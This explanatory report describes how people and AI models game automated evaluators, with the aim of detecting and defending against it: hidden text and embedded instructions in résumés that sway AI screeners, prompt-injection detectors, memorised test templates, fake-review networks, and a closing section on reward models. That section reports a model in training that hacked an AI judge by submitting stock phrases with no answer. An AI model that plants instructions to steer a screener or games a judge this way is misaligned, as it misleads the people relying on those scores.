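Those results are weaker than they sound, because the screener was a simple program, not a language model. Barach wrote it to follow instructions outside the marked area and ignore those inside it, so separation was bound to work. The test does show how filters can miss a reworded instruction. The software can't yet handle PDF or Word files, which many applicants send. Still, the whole defence takes under half a millisecond per document and adds about 55 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt, so an operator has little reason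 not to use it on every submission.

Roy and colleagues tried separation on real models. They put instructions at the top, middle or end of résumés and compared an unprotected screener with several defences. One defence warned the model that the résumé was not a source of instructions, and another replaced every space in the résumé with a marker to distinguish its text from the rest of the prompt. They report that the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 96% to below 6%, but this didn't hold for every model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the warning alone stopped every attack. MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved greatly with the warning and the markers, while Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the embedded instructions. An operator therefore has to test the defence on its own model, and again whenever the model changes.

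Reading the model's explanation is a poor substitute for this test. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request, from a user or inside a résumé, reversed a decision, the justification also became faulty. In one example, the model changed a requirement from "not met" to "met" and supplied a reason, so a recruiter who read only the explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

Roy and colleagues used fixed attacks, so they didn't test applicants who keep adjusting their wording until something works. They also didn't study what recruiters did with the results or how well the chosen candidates performed. Neither their defences nor Barach's can stop a false claim made openly. The model is supposed to treat claims as evidence, so the only way to stop a false one is to check it.

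#### Applicants who rewrite with AI

Many applicants use a language model to improve a truthful résumé, and those with a better model or more skill at using it gain an advantage. *Two Tickets Are Better than One* (Cohen, Hong, Hsieh and Shen, 2025) proposes that the employer also rewrite every résumé with a language model and consider both versions.

Suppose two equally good applicants have plain résumés that would each score 70, and a good rewrite adds ten points. One submits a rewritten résumé and scores 80, while the other submits the plain one. If the employer rewrites the plain résumé and uses the higher score, both applicants get 80. The employer can then set a high cutoff without rejecting people just because they lacked access to a good model.

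The researchers prove that this can make hiring fairer and more accurate when the employer sets its passing score so that no unqualified applicant passes. They also tested the method on real résumés with an open-source screening tool. The scheme evens out differences in presentation, but a job the applicant invented will remain after the rewrite. The employer's model may also invent details, so the employer should compare the rewrite with the original before relying on it. Each application also needs an extra rewrite and a second score.

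### What tasks to set

#### Varied questions

Varying the questions makes memorised answers less useful. If a test has 20 possible questions and a coach prepares students for five, a student has a one in four chance of getting a prepared question. With 200 questions, the chance is one in forty.

A template that fits any topic will still work if only the topic changes, so the kind of task has to vary too. A test could ask one person to summarise an unfamiliar passage and another to answer a specific objection. The scorer must reward answers that deal with the passage or the objection, or the template will keep working.

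New questions take time to write and try out, and they are unfair if some are harder than others. Suppose luck with a single question typically moves a score by six points. A capable person could then fail because they drew a hard question. If each person answers four shorter questions and the evaluator averages the results, the typical effect of luck halves to three points. The evaluator should also try out the questions on similar groups of people and adjust scores for difficulty.

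#### Random checks

An evaluator that accepts written applications can check some of them at random by holding a ten-minute conversation about the same material.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 2,000 pass, and the evaluator can hold 500 conversations to check people, taking about 83 hours in total. If it selects from everyone, each person has a 5% chance of being checked. If it selects only from those who pass, the chance is 25%. If a check always reveals the problem and reverses the decision, that 25% chance removes about a quarter of an exploit's value for someone who needs it to pass. The $500 exploit in the earlier example would then be worth $375.

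It makes sense to reserve perhaps 50 of the 500 conversations for people who failed, because checking only people who pass would never reveal qualified people who failed. The operator can also use the checks to see whether high scores still mean what they used to, which may be more valuable than the deterrent effect.

Selecting people at random for a conversation to check their work is fairer than selecting those whose writing looks suspicious, because it doesn't single out people with an unusual style. The conversation may put some people at a disadvantage, including those who stammer or have no quiet room. The evaluator should tell everyone about the checks in advance and offer another format that tests the same skill.

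#### Human assessment

Human judges can notice when a fluent answer has no content, but they are slow. Reading 10,000 essays at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours. If 15% of essays score close to the pass mark, reading only those takes 150 hours. But a strong exploit, such as the Edgenuity keywords, can lift an essay far above the mark, where no one would read it. The evaluator therefore also needs random checks of the other essays.

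People aren't automatically fairer than software. Roy and colleagues cite experiments in which human recruiters in the United States and India discriminated, and another in which biased AI recommendations changed the decisions of the people reviewing them. Judges should work from a shared guide, without seeing names or the machine's score. Double marking, where two people assess the same work, can then show how far they agree.

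### When to retrain

Retraining a scorer on new data can take a long time to counter gaming. Björkegren and colleagues simulated an evaluator with three features, in which by far the best predictor was also the easiest to fake. An ordinary rule's mean squared error, which weights large mistakes heavily, rose from 0.27 before anyone responded to the rule to about 3,961 afterwards. A rule designed to be robust to gaming had an error of 1.94 after people responded.

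They then retrained the ordinary rule repeatedly, letting people respond each time. The 2025 version of the paper has a similar simulation with different settings, in which the evaluator retrained only on the latest data. Because the settings differ, the figures are comparable within each column but not between them:

| Ordinary rule | 2020: all past data | 2025: latest data only |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 3,961 | 4,198 |
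| Retrained once | 626 | 1,491 |
| Retrained twice | 8.4 | 4,215 |
| Retrained three times | 4.4 | 1,488 |
| Retrained 1,000 times | 1.96 | 8,401 |
| Robust rule, for comparison | 1.94 | 6.86 |

When the evaluator used all past data, it took about a thousand rounds to match the robust rule almost exactly. Most of the improvement came much sooner, and the error was 2.1 after 100 rounds. But an evaluator may have to wait a long time between rounds to learn who was really qualified. If a lender needs a year to see who repays, even three rounds take three years, and the first two rules do great damage.

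Retraining only on the latest data makes the rule swing back and forth. The first rule gives the best predictor a weight of about 3, so people fake it. In the data from that round, a high value mostly indicates that someone is good at faking, so retraining cuts the weight to about zero. The new rule puts large weights on the other two features, and people fake those instead. Since nobody has a reason to fake the best predictor anymore, it predicts well again, and the next retraining restores its weight to about 3. Including older data in the training dampens the swings because those data cover periods both with and without faking.

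An operator could easily miss this problem. In the 2025 simulation, each new rule fitted its training data with an error of about 2 or less and failed only when people responded to it. The robust rule had a training error of 7.27, so an operator who compared training errors before launch would have chosen the wrong rule.

Björkegren and colleagues picked these settings to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, and they gave the robust rule accurate information about the costs of faking. When they instead gave it doubled costs and ignored how changing one feature affects another, the rule's error in the 2020 simulation rose from 1.94 to 10.8. Retraining on all the data then cut the error to 4.4 after one round and 2.5 after two. An operator who can't measure the costs precisely may therefore do well to start with a rough estimate and retrain a few times.

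Retraining makes most sense when random checks show that the link between scores and the construct has changed, or after the operator fixes a known exploit. The new training data should include independent measurements of the construct, such as the results of those checks, because a scorer trained on its own past decisions would repeat its mistakes. The operator should also keep the data from earlier versions. Retraining frequently on a fixed schedule carries a further risk, because faster adjustment in the lending model described earlier made lenders more likely to end up accepting fakes.

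### A test before launch

The earlier test of a circulating tip works only once somebody has heard of the tip. To find unknown exploits, an operator can pay people to look for them and share what they find. Björkegren and colleagues did something similar, which they compared to hiring friendly hackers to find security flaws. They held focus groups to find the best ways to change each kind of phone behaviour, then discussed the methods with every participant at the start.

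A test for an essay or application scorer could run for two weeks with 180 people who resemble the real applicants, including some with little technical skill:

1. Ask everyone to do the task honestly, and have human judges rate the results for the construct.
2. Randomly divide the participants into 30 groups of six. In 15 groups, members share a message board. In the other 15, they work alone.
3. Give everyone the information that real applicants will have, and let them submit repeatedly. They can use AI tools and search for advice.
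4. Pay for time, for higher scores and for sharing. People who find a method should earn a bonus whenever it works for someone else in their group, so that they lose nothing by revealing it. Pay a smaller amount for reports of methods that failed.
5. Record how long each method takes to learn and use, and who can't manage it. These are rough estimates of manipulation costs, which the operator can use to adjust the weights.
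6. Have judges who don't know the scores or groups rate the final submissions, to separate gaming from improvement.
7. Fix the problems and repeat the test with new participants. Give them the list of earlier discoveries at the start, since real applicants will eventually have one too.

Comparing the two sets of groups shows how much sharing adds to what people find alone. The operator should compare group averages, because members who share advice don't produce independent results. If results within a group are weakly correlated (0.1), this design would detect a difference of about half a standard deviation roughly four times in five. Paying participants $15 an hour for six hours each would cost $16,200, plus bonuses and the judges' pay.

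The operator should decide before the test how many unqualified people it can accept among those who pass. Even if none of the 90 people in the sharing groups passes wrongly, the true rate of wrong passes could still be about 3%.

Participants need a clear promise that their scores will have no effect outside the test. They should also agree not to publish an exploit until the operator has had a set period, such as 90 days, to fix it. Thousands of applicants will have more time than 180 testers and will find exploits the testers missed, so it is worth keeping a small paid group to test each major update before release.

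## How to detect coached submissions and act on a flag

Some people will game even a well-designed scorer, so the operator also has to look for signs of an exploit, either within one submission or in a pattern across many. Coaching alone is no reason to penalise anyone, because much of it teaches the skill being evaluated. Any sign of an exploit can be a false alarm, and the operator should decide how to treat flagged people based on how often that happens.

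### Hidden text in résumés

Hidden text is one of the easier exploits to detect, because software can compare the text in a file with the text a reader would see. Zhang and colleagues did this for 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting-software company, which removed names and contact details first. Of these, 83,277 came from a system that matched applicants to jobs between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

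The researchers built two detectors. The Hybrid Cascade Detector (HCD) uses fixed rules to find text that is tiny, almost the same colour as the background, or otherwise nearly invisible. A language model then checks only those passages to determine whether somebody hid them to influence screening. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer (VDA) gives a model page images and all the text that software can extract, and prompts it to identify what a human reader would miss.

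Zhang and colleagues compared the detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked some of the results by hand:

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Contained deliberately hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| HCD only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| VDA only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

From these checks they estimate a precision of 86.1% for HCD and 92.7% for VDA. HCD's false alarms typically came from harmless content, such as decorative text in the background colour or watermark fragments left by a file converter. VDA's model sometimes labelled visible text as hidden.

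HCD took 1.35 seconds and cost $0.0001 per résumé on average, while VDA took 24.82 seconds and cost $0.0134. For 200,000 résumés, that is about $20 for HCD and $2,680 for VDA. VDA also timed out on some very long documents, which was the main reason about a quarter of the résumés from the matching system dropped out of the comparison. The precision figures may therefore not hold for long résumés.

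The study provides weaker evidence about recall. Finding no hidden text in 100 unflagged résumés is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, the detectors would have missed some 1,800 résumés, compared with the roughly 720 they found. The real number may be far lower, but showing this would take a much larger sample.

The researchers then ran HCD, the cheaper detector, on the full collection and flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%. They call this a lower bound because HCD misses some hidden text. But HCD's precision is 86.1%, so about 280 of the flags are wrong. Removing them would lower the rate to 0.9%, before adding any missed cases.

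In the employers' systems, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to the end of 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching system, the share fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%, although the number of flagged résumés kept growing because more people applied. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they had no data to test either explanation.

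More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden qualifications or keywords rather than instructions to the software. The hidden text was most often a list of skills and sometimes requirements copied from the job advertisement. Applicants were already doing this in 2019, presumably to influence keyword searches. The researchers had no data on hiring decisions, so nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview.

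### Why general detectors failed

Several existing detectors look for prompt injection, which means text planted in a document to influence a language model that reads it. Zhang and colleagues tried three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had hidden text:

| Detector | Résumés flagged (approximate) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 12 | 58.3% | 7% |
| PromptGuard | 11 | 45.5% | 5% |
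| DataSentinel | More than 9,000 | 0.9% | 87% |

PromptArmor and PromptGuard look for commands, and few applicants had written any. Most detectors can also miss a short command in a long résumé. A hidden list of programming languages reads like a visible one, so a detector that sees only the extracted text can't tell them apart. DataSentinel caught most of the hidden text only because it flagged nearly everything.

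Both HCD and VDA had already flagged the 100 résumés, so the test can't show how well either would detect unfamiliar tricks. Still, the results show that operators should test a detector on their own submissions before buying it.

### Memorised templates in Pearson's English test

Memorised templates are harder to detect because they appear openly in the answer, and honest answers contain some of the same phrases. Many people take PTE Academic, an English test from the education company Pearson, to get a university place or a visa. *Maintaining test integrity through integration of human judgement and AI systems* (Hughes and Clesham, 2024) describes how Pearson looks for templates in three tasks: writing an essay of 200 to 300 words, describing an image in 40 seconds, and retelling a short lecture in 40 seconds.

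Since its launch in 2009, the test had given off-topic answers a score of zero. This caught crude templates, but later templates had gaps for the topic and could look relevant to almost any question. Some test takers even decided beforehand which colours and numbers to mention when describing an image, whether or not the image contained them.

Pearson first built a repository of known templates. For essays, software extracted passages that recurred across large numbers of real responses. Researchers then removed phrases that belong in any essay and traced each remaining template to a coaching website or forum. For the speaking tasks, people labelled templates by hand. The same templates turned up across many questions, so test takers were memorising all-purpose answers rather than answers to leaked questions.

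The detector gives each response a gaming score from 0 to 1, based on how closely the response matches known templates, how densely the template text is packed, how much original content it has and whether it is coherent as a whole. Pearson trained the detector on human judgements, so a higher score means a human rater is more likely to call the response gamed.

From 2022 the system automatically gave zero to responses above a threshold. An error could substantially lower a test taker's writing score. According to Pearson's *Scoring Information for Teachers and Partners*, the essay task makes up about 31% of that score on an average test, and a response that gets zero for content earns no other points.

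#### How good the validation was

Before using the automatic zeros, Pearson had two people independently judge 2,000 essays and 1,000 spoken responses without seeing the gaming scores:

| | Essays | Spoken responses |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by both raters | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Raters agreed | 1,530 | 823 |
| Flagged by the system although both raters had cleared them | 16 | 0 |
| Errors remaining after Pearson's own review | 0 | 0 |

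The validation left out the 470 essays and 177 spoken responses on which the raters disagreed. These were probably the hardest cases, and the live system has to score such responses too. Hughes and Clesham don't report how many of the excluded responses the system flagged.

The 16 disputed flags were 1.04% of the agreed essays. The paper doesn't give the total number of flags, so readers can't work out the precision, which is the share of flags that were right. The 16 would be 40% of the flags if the system flagged 40 of the 1,530 essays, but 4% if it flagged 400. The paper doesn't report recall either. In the later study by Samant and colleagues, a detector for the same test missed about two in five heavily templated essays.

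Pearson reviewed the 16 disputed essays itself and decided that the system had been right every time, because every essay contained a lot of text from known templates. Pearson may be right, since a rater who has never seen a template can easily mistake it for original writing. But the reviewers knew that the system had flagged these essays, and they worked for the company that wanted to use it. Pearson could have run a stronger check by mixing the 16 with unflagged essays and sending them all to outside experts who had the template repository but didn't know which essays had been flagged.

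The spoken results are more reassuring. But even if all 823 responses had been honest and none had been falsely flagged, the true rate of false flags could be as high as about 0.4%, or 40 in every 10,000.

#### Human marking and new tasks

Pearson set the threshold for automatic zeros high, which let through responses with less obvious templates. In 2024 it added human raters to score the content of every image description and retold lecture. Western Overseas' *LATEST UPDATE*, a post on an agent's website, gives the starting date as 4 November. Under Pearson's design, raters would see a label saying whether the system had found significant, some, or little to no evidence of gaming. If the rater's and the system's content scores differed, a senior rater would decide.

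In a field test with 998 people, speaking scores with and without the human raters had a correlation of 0.95, so most people's scores would hardly change. The correlation can't show whether the raters caught the right people, because a few large changes barely affect it. The raters in the field test also didn't see the labels.

Raters can learn from the labels about templates they haven't seen, but the labels may also sway their decisions. Pearson planned to use those decisions to improve the detector, which could then be trained partly on its own labels. An operator can limit this by hiding the label from raters for a random share of responses and training only on those.

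On 7 August 2025 Pearson introduced two speaking tasks, in which people respond to a situation or summarise a group discussion. It announced them along with scoring changes meant to detect copied or unoriginal responses (Pearson, 2025). AI and a person now both score content in seven of the 22 question types, including the essay, according to Pearson's *PTE changes 2025*. The raters don't learn the test taker's name or origin and never judge pronunciation. Pearson says they see only the response, so it is unclear whether they still get the labels.

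TOEFL Resources, a test-preparation site, notes that searching the web will miss some templates, because some students pay well-known tutors for personal ones that never appear online and that nobody else uses. Comparing responses with each other won't reveal these either, but each one distorts only one score. If a tutor reuses passages to save time, comparing responses can reveal the overlap.

### Shared wording and sudden shifts

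An operator can look for shared wording without a repository. One simple method is to break each text into overlapping runs of eight words and count how many runs two texts share. A 250-word essay has 243 such runs. If two such essays share a 100-word passage, they have 93 runs in common out of 393 different runs, a similarity of 24%. Two essays written independently on the same topic will usually share almost none, because stock phrases like "on the other hand" are shorter than eight words.

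Before comparing submissions, the operator should remove any text copied from the question. It should also check whether people whose submissions share a passage attended the same class or used the same official guide. Many people now write with the help of the same few language models, which may produce similar sentences without any coaching.

Coaching can also change one feature of people's essays without giving them any sentences in common. Suppose 4% of essays normally contain a certain phrase. Among 2,000 essays a week, the operator should expect about 80 with the phrase, and the count will usually be within about 18 of that. A count of 120 is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the operator monitors 500 features and investigates every rise of more than two standard deviations, it will get about 11 false alarms a week. Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces that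 to about one a year.

A sudden shift may have an innocent cause, such as a new question or a different group of applicants. To find out, the operator can have human judges rate a sample from before and after the shift, as in the earlier test of a circulating tip. A rumour can cause a shift even if its advice is useless, so the operator should also check whether the feature that shifted affects the score.

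These signs are stronger evidence about the group than about any one person. They justify fixing a question or testing the scorer, but they are weak grounds for penalising someone whose essay happens to contain the phrase.

### Networks of accounts

People can reword a text more easily than they can replace the accounts they depend on. *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) uses the network of reviewers to find merchants who buy fake reviews on Amazon. These merchants hire from a limited pool of reviewers, so their products have many reviewers in common, while ordinary products get reviews from millions of unconnected customers.

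The researchers compared the roughly 1,500 products from the Facebook groups described earlier with 2,714 competing products, and treated two products as linked if the same person had reviewed both. Two measures of these links were especially useful. The clustering coefficient is the share of a product's linked products that are also linked to each other. Eigenvector centrality is high when a product is linked to others that are themselves well connected.

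They trained a classifier on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest. The last column below isn't from the paper. It shows what the precision would be if 5% of products bought reviews, instead of more than a third as in this sample:

| Information used | Buyers correctly flagged | Other products correctly cleared | Precision if 5% buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 79.7% | 83.9% | 21% |
| The two best network measures | 78.7% | 83.2% | 20% |
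| Ratings, dates and similar data | 74.8% | 85.8% | 22% |
| Review text | 55.9% | 92.9% | 29% |
| Images | 34.3% | 79.2% | 8% |
| Everything | 83.2% | 88.1% | 27% |

Network information caught more review buyers than any other single type of information, but review text cleared more honest products. Review text is therefore better suited to a platform that wants to avoid false accusations, although He et al. argue that network information is especially suitable for this because it caught the most buyers. At these settings, most flags would be wrong on a site where 5% of merchants bought reviews. A stricter threshold would make a larger share of flags correct but catch fewer buyers. Some sellers of the comparison products may also have bought reviews without the researchers noticing, in which case the true figures are better.

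The network's main advantage is that merchants can't easily disguise it. Reviewers can avoid suspicious phrases, but merchants have to find new reviewers to stop sharing them.

An operator may have no confirmed cases to train on. To test detection without them, He et al. sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups, using network and other data but no labels. Two groups with 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This overlap is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers identified the suspected buyers with their own classifier, which relied heavily on the same network measures.

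Outsiders can find such networks too. In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the recruited reviewers they had independently observed. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 belonged to products they had seen in recruitment groups. The other 13 weren't necessarily false alarms, since their merchants may have recruited reviewers elsewhere. Precision is probably lower further down the list, because the top 100 are the clearest cases.

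For essays or applications, an operator could link accounts that share a payment card, a device or a rare passage. Honest people can be linked this way too, since siblings may use the same computer and a charity may help hundreds of people apply from one office. A link is a reason to look more closely at the work, not proof that anyone gamed the evaluation.

### Comparing schools, agents and other organisations

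When organisations submit material for many people, the operator may want to know which organisations to audit. Picking those with the highest scores or the most suspicious phrases can be unfair, because their people may really differ from those at other organisations.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, study this problem in American health insurance. The government pays private insurers more for patients with more diagnoses, which gives insurers a reason to report diagnoses that patients don't have. The researchers assume that each insurer chooses the share of patients d to report as having an illness, so as to maximise:

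R(d) − λ · c(d − d*)

Here d* is the true share, R is the payment, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ measures how reluctant the insurer is to exaggerate.

Suppose R(d) is d and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The insurer then exaggerates by 1/(2λ). An insurer with λ = 10 and a true rate of 5% reports 10%, and one with λ = 30 and a true rate of 12% reports about 14%. An auditor who looked only at reported rates would investigate the second insurer, even though it exaggerates by less than two percentage points and the first exaggerates by five.

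Chang and colleagues prove that an auditor can't calculate λ without knowing the true rate, but it can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for similar patients. The same idea works for schools. If pupils at one school use a suspicious phrase much more often than pupils elsewhere with similar grades and backgrounds, that school is a better candidate for an audit than one that only has high scores.

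In simulations with 20 organisations, auditing the seven that ranked highest caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average. An ordinary detector of unusual data caught 52%. These figures are for organisations that served very different people. When they served similar people, the ordinary detector did slightly better overall, measured across all numbers of audits. Ranking by payment alone could be worse than choosing at random.

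The evidence from real data is thin. The researchers ranked American states by how readily providers seemed to report diabetes, then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health care. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of certain therapy providers that were run for profit (p = 0.036). With 104 comparisons, chance alone would produce about four p-values that low.

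The method also treats every difference it can't otherwise explain as gaming, but a school may use a phrase more often because a good teacher there likes it. Chang and colleagues warn that people could use such rankings against those least able to defend themselves. They recommend first running the method alongside existing audits without acting on its results.

### Scores that stop predicting performance

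An exploit that leaves no trace in the text may still show up later, when people with high scores do worse than earlier high scorers did. Suppose 85% of university students with high English scores used to pass their first year, but only 75% do now, while students with middling scores do as well as before. With 400 high scorers in each year, chance would rarely produce so large a drop.

The operator can also estimate what share of high scores were gamed. If 75% of high scorers pass overall, and the pass rate is 45% for those who gamed the test and still 85% for the rest, then a quarter of the high scorers gamed it, since 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 45% = 75%.

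The first year may simply have become harder. But if another measure, such as school grades, still predicts who passes and the English score no longer does, the problem is probably in the test. This method can reveal exploits nobody has heard of, but the results take a year and don't identify who used them. The random conversations recommended earlier give an answer sooner.

### What a flag means when gaming is rare

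Suppose an operator receives 10,000 submissions and 1% of them are gamed. Its detector catches 90% of gamed submissions and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones. It therefore flags 90 of the 100 gamed submissions and 198 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only 31% of the 288 flags are correct.

The same detector is much more reliable when gaming is common:

| Share of submissions gamed | Gamed submissions flagged | Honest submissions flagged | Precision |
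|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 30% | 2,700 | 140 | 95% |

If penalties work and fewer people game the test, a larger share of flags will be wrong, even though the detector hasn't changed. A penalty that was reasonable when an exploit was popular may therefore become unjust once the exploit is rare.

An operator can estimate the share of gamed submissions from the share it flags:

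share gamed = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 1%. The result is sensitive to the false-positive rate. If that rate were actually 2.5% instead of 2%, the same 288 flags would imply that only about 0.4% of submissions were gamed.

### Choosing between a zero, a review, a retest and no action

To compare the options, suppose a human reviewer upholds 80% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones. Suppose also that on a supervised retest with a new question, 90% of the people who gamed the test do much worse, and so do 5% of honest people because they have a bad day.

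| Response to the 288 flags | People who gamed and lose their score | Honest people who lose their score | Honest people who have to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatic zero | 90 | 198 | 0 |
| Human review | 72 | 10 | 0 |
| Retest for everyone flagged | 81 | 10 | 198 |
| Human review, then a retest if upheld | 65 | Fewer than 1 | 10 |

At ten minutes each, reviewing all 288 submissions would take 48 hours. A review followed by a retest lets a few more people get away with gaming, but honest people hardly ever lose their scores. The invented reviewers may be more accurate than real ones, since Pearson's raters disagreed with each other about roughly one response in five. A retest helps most when an honest person's style misled the detector, because the same style may also mislead a reviewer.

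Whether to penalise people straight away depends on how bad each mistake is. Let h be the harm of penalising an honest person and g the harm of letting a gamed submission pass. A penalty does more good than harm only if:

precision > h / (h + g)

With a precision of 31%, an automatic zero makes sense only if wrongly penalising someone is less than half as bad as letting a gamed submission through. If a wrongful penalty is ten times as bad, precision has to be above 91%. In the example, the detector would then have to flag no more than nine of the 9,900 honest submissions, a rate below 0.1%. To be reasonably sure the rate is that low, the operator would need to test the detector on about 3,300 honest submissions and get no false flags.

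Two different signs are better evidence than one. In the résumé study, all 100 checked files that both detectors flagged contained deliberately hidden text, compared with about half to three-fifths of the checked files that only one flagged. The signs have to be reasonably independent, because a second detector trained on the same templates as the first would mostly repeat its mistakes.

The penalty should also fit the exploit:

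- If a file contains hidden text, the operator can delete it and score what remains. This removes the advantage without accusing anyone, which matters because a résumé-writing service or a file converter may have put the text there.
- If part of an answer matches a template, raters can score only the original part. A retest makes sense when there is too little left to judge.
- If many people share a passage but the operator can't tell who was dishonest, it is usually better to change the question and leave past scores alone.
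- A ban or a report to an employer should require strong evidence about that particular person, after a review and a chance to reply.

He et al. advise against banning merchants that their classifier flags. A ban would punish some honest merchants by mistake and give dishonest ones a reason to buy fake reviews for a competitor to get it expelled. They recommend lowering a flagged merchant's search position instead. That can also reduce an honest merchant's sales, so merchants need a way to appeal it too.

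Before penalizing anyone, the operator should run the detector for at least one round without acting on its flags. Reviewers can judge the flagged submissions mixed with unflagged ones, without knowing which is which. This measures precision well but recall badly, because few unflagged submissions are gamed. In the example, only ten of the 9,712 are, so a random sample of 500 would probably contain one or none. To estimate recall, the operator can add gamed submissions written by volunteers, such as the paid testers described earlier, though the estimate will cover only the exploits those volunteers know.

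### Evidence and appeals

A person can't answer an accusation without knowing what it is. The operator should tell them which part of their submission caused the flag, which rule it may have broken and what will happen next. If the submission matched a known template, the operator could show the two passages side by side. The coach already has the template, so this reveals little about the detector. The operator can still keep its thresholds and the rest of its repository private.

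Pearson gives people less than this. Test takers can pay for a rescore, in which two people independently judge every extended response and a third decides if they differ, so the second opinion doesn't depend on the software. But the new score is final even if it is lower, and Pearson doesn't explain why a score changed. A later appeal checks only whether the rescore followed the correct procedure. *AI can improve test fairness, but human judgement remains vital* (Martin, 2026) reports that speakers at a Pearson admissions conference in November 2026 wanted universities to expect openness about how a test uses AI. Test takers whose essays got zero need that openness at least as much as universities do.

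An appeal should go to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision and can change the result. That person should judge the work before seeing the flag. Appealing should carry no risk of a lower score, and any fee should be refunded if the appeal succeeds. The appeal also has to be quick, because a decision that arrives after a university deadline is of little use.

A low number of appeals doesn't prove that a detector is accurate. If the operator in the example gave automatic zeros and one in ten of the 198 honest people it penalized appealed, it would receive only about 20 appeals from them. The others might not know they could appeal, or might be unable to afford it. The operator should therefore also review a random sample of unchallenged penalties.

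### Honest people who learned the same phrases

Memorising phrases is an ordinary part of learning a language, and teachers often give a whole class the same list. Hughes and Clesham acknowledge that a good essay needs some common phrases to organise it. Pearson's raters are supposed to call a response gamed only if much of it is memorised and the original part doesn't properly address the question. The second condition protects a student who opens with a sentence from class and then makes a real argument.

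Other people follow bad advice in good faith. Hughes and Clesham describe test takers whose coaches told them to imitate a British accent, speak like a robot or repeat themselves to avoid silence. They write that these people don't intend to cheat, which is one reason Pearson prefers the word "gaming". A score can fairly reflect what such a person failed to show, but a permanent record of misconduct would punish them for trusting a coach.

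An average false-positive rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose a tenth of honest test takers attended schools that teach the same set of phrases, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of them but only 1.1% of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2%, but half of the 198 wrong flags are for students from those schools. The operator should compare false flags by school, first language and test centre, using blind reviews or retests to determine who was honest.

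Flagging more people from groups with higher rates of gaming would make this worse. In the newer set of résumés, HCD flagged 1.29% of those from Asia and 1.01% of those from North America. Nearly 99% of applicants from both regions had no flag, so knowing where someone comes from is almost no help in predicting whether they hid text.

When a school produces many false flags, the operator can add the school's common phrases to the detector's ignore list and tell its teachers which habits to avoid. The operator should do this before the next test and correct the scores of everyone those phrases have already affected, including those who never appealed.

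## How reward models fare when users adapt to them

People who rate a chatbot's answers can affect how it later treats everybody, because developers use such ratings in training. Many developers use a reward model, which is trained on human judgements to score another AI model's outputs. A reward model is also an evaluator, but it usually scores the work of AI models rather than people, and the people who might distort its scores are often the ones supplying the judgements.

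### How a reward model works

Training usually starts with pairs of answers to the same question. People choose the answer they prefer, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is:

chance that a person prefers A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The chance is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A's score is one point higher, and 88% if A's score is two points higher.

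The developer then trains the chatbot against the reward model. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually combine several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, and says that the weight of each signal shapes the final model.

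Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on ratings. Others use an ordinary language model as a judge, which compares each answer with a reference solution and replies yes or no. The answer gets a reward of 1 for a yes and 0 for a no.

### Who is adapting

The earlier lessons apply differently to applicants, to users who rate answers and to an AI model in training:

| Who adapts | What they can change | Lessons that carry over | What is different |
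|---|---|---|---|
| People whose work a fixed AI judge scores | Their own submissions | Nearly all of them, including random checks and tests of circulating tips | One error may work on almost any question |
| Users whose ratings train a model | The scoring rule itself | How advice spreads, why shared beliefs cause errors, how to detect coordination | There is no pass mark, and a single rating rarely benefits the person who gives it |
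| An AI model in training | Its answers | Measuring the construct in a second way, and scoring features that are hard to fake | It needs no coach, makes a huge number of attempts and bears almost no cost for faking |

Saturation matters for applicants who compete in a ranking, but a model in training can keep earning the same reward from an exploit. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its starting point. This works a little like a manipulation cost, but it penalises useful changes as well as exploits.

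### Judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a serious weakness in AI judges when a training run went wrong. They were training a model on reasoning questions, with a larger model as the judge. The trained model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the questions and was submitting stock phrases that could introduce any solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

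The researchers then tested a range of judges with ten responses that contained no answer, using five sets of questions. On one set of general questions, two commercial models wrongly accepted fewer than 1% of these responses on average, another accepted about 10%, and three open-weight models accepted more than half. The highest individual error rates were above 80%.

Those judges are old by late 2026. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes the same weakness and others, such as judges being swayed by small changes to characters that don't alter the meaning. It reviews earlier experiments, so it can't show how often the newest judges make such errors.

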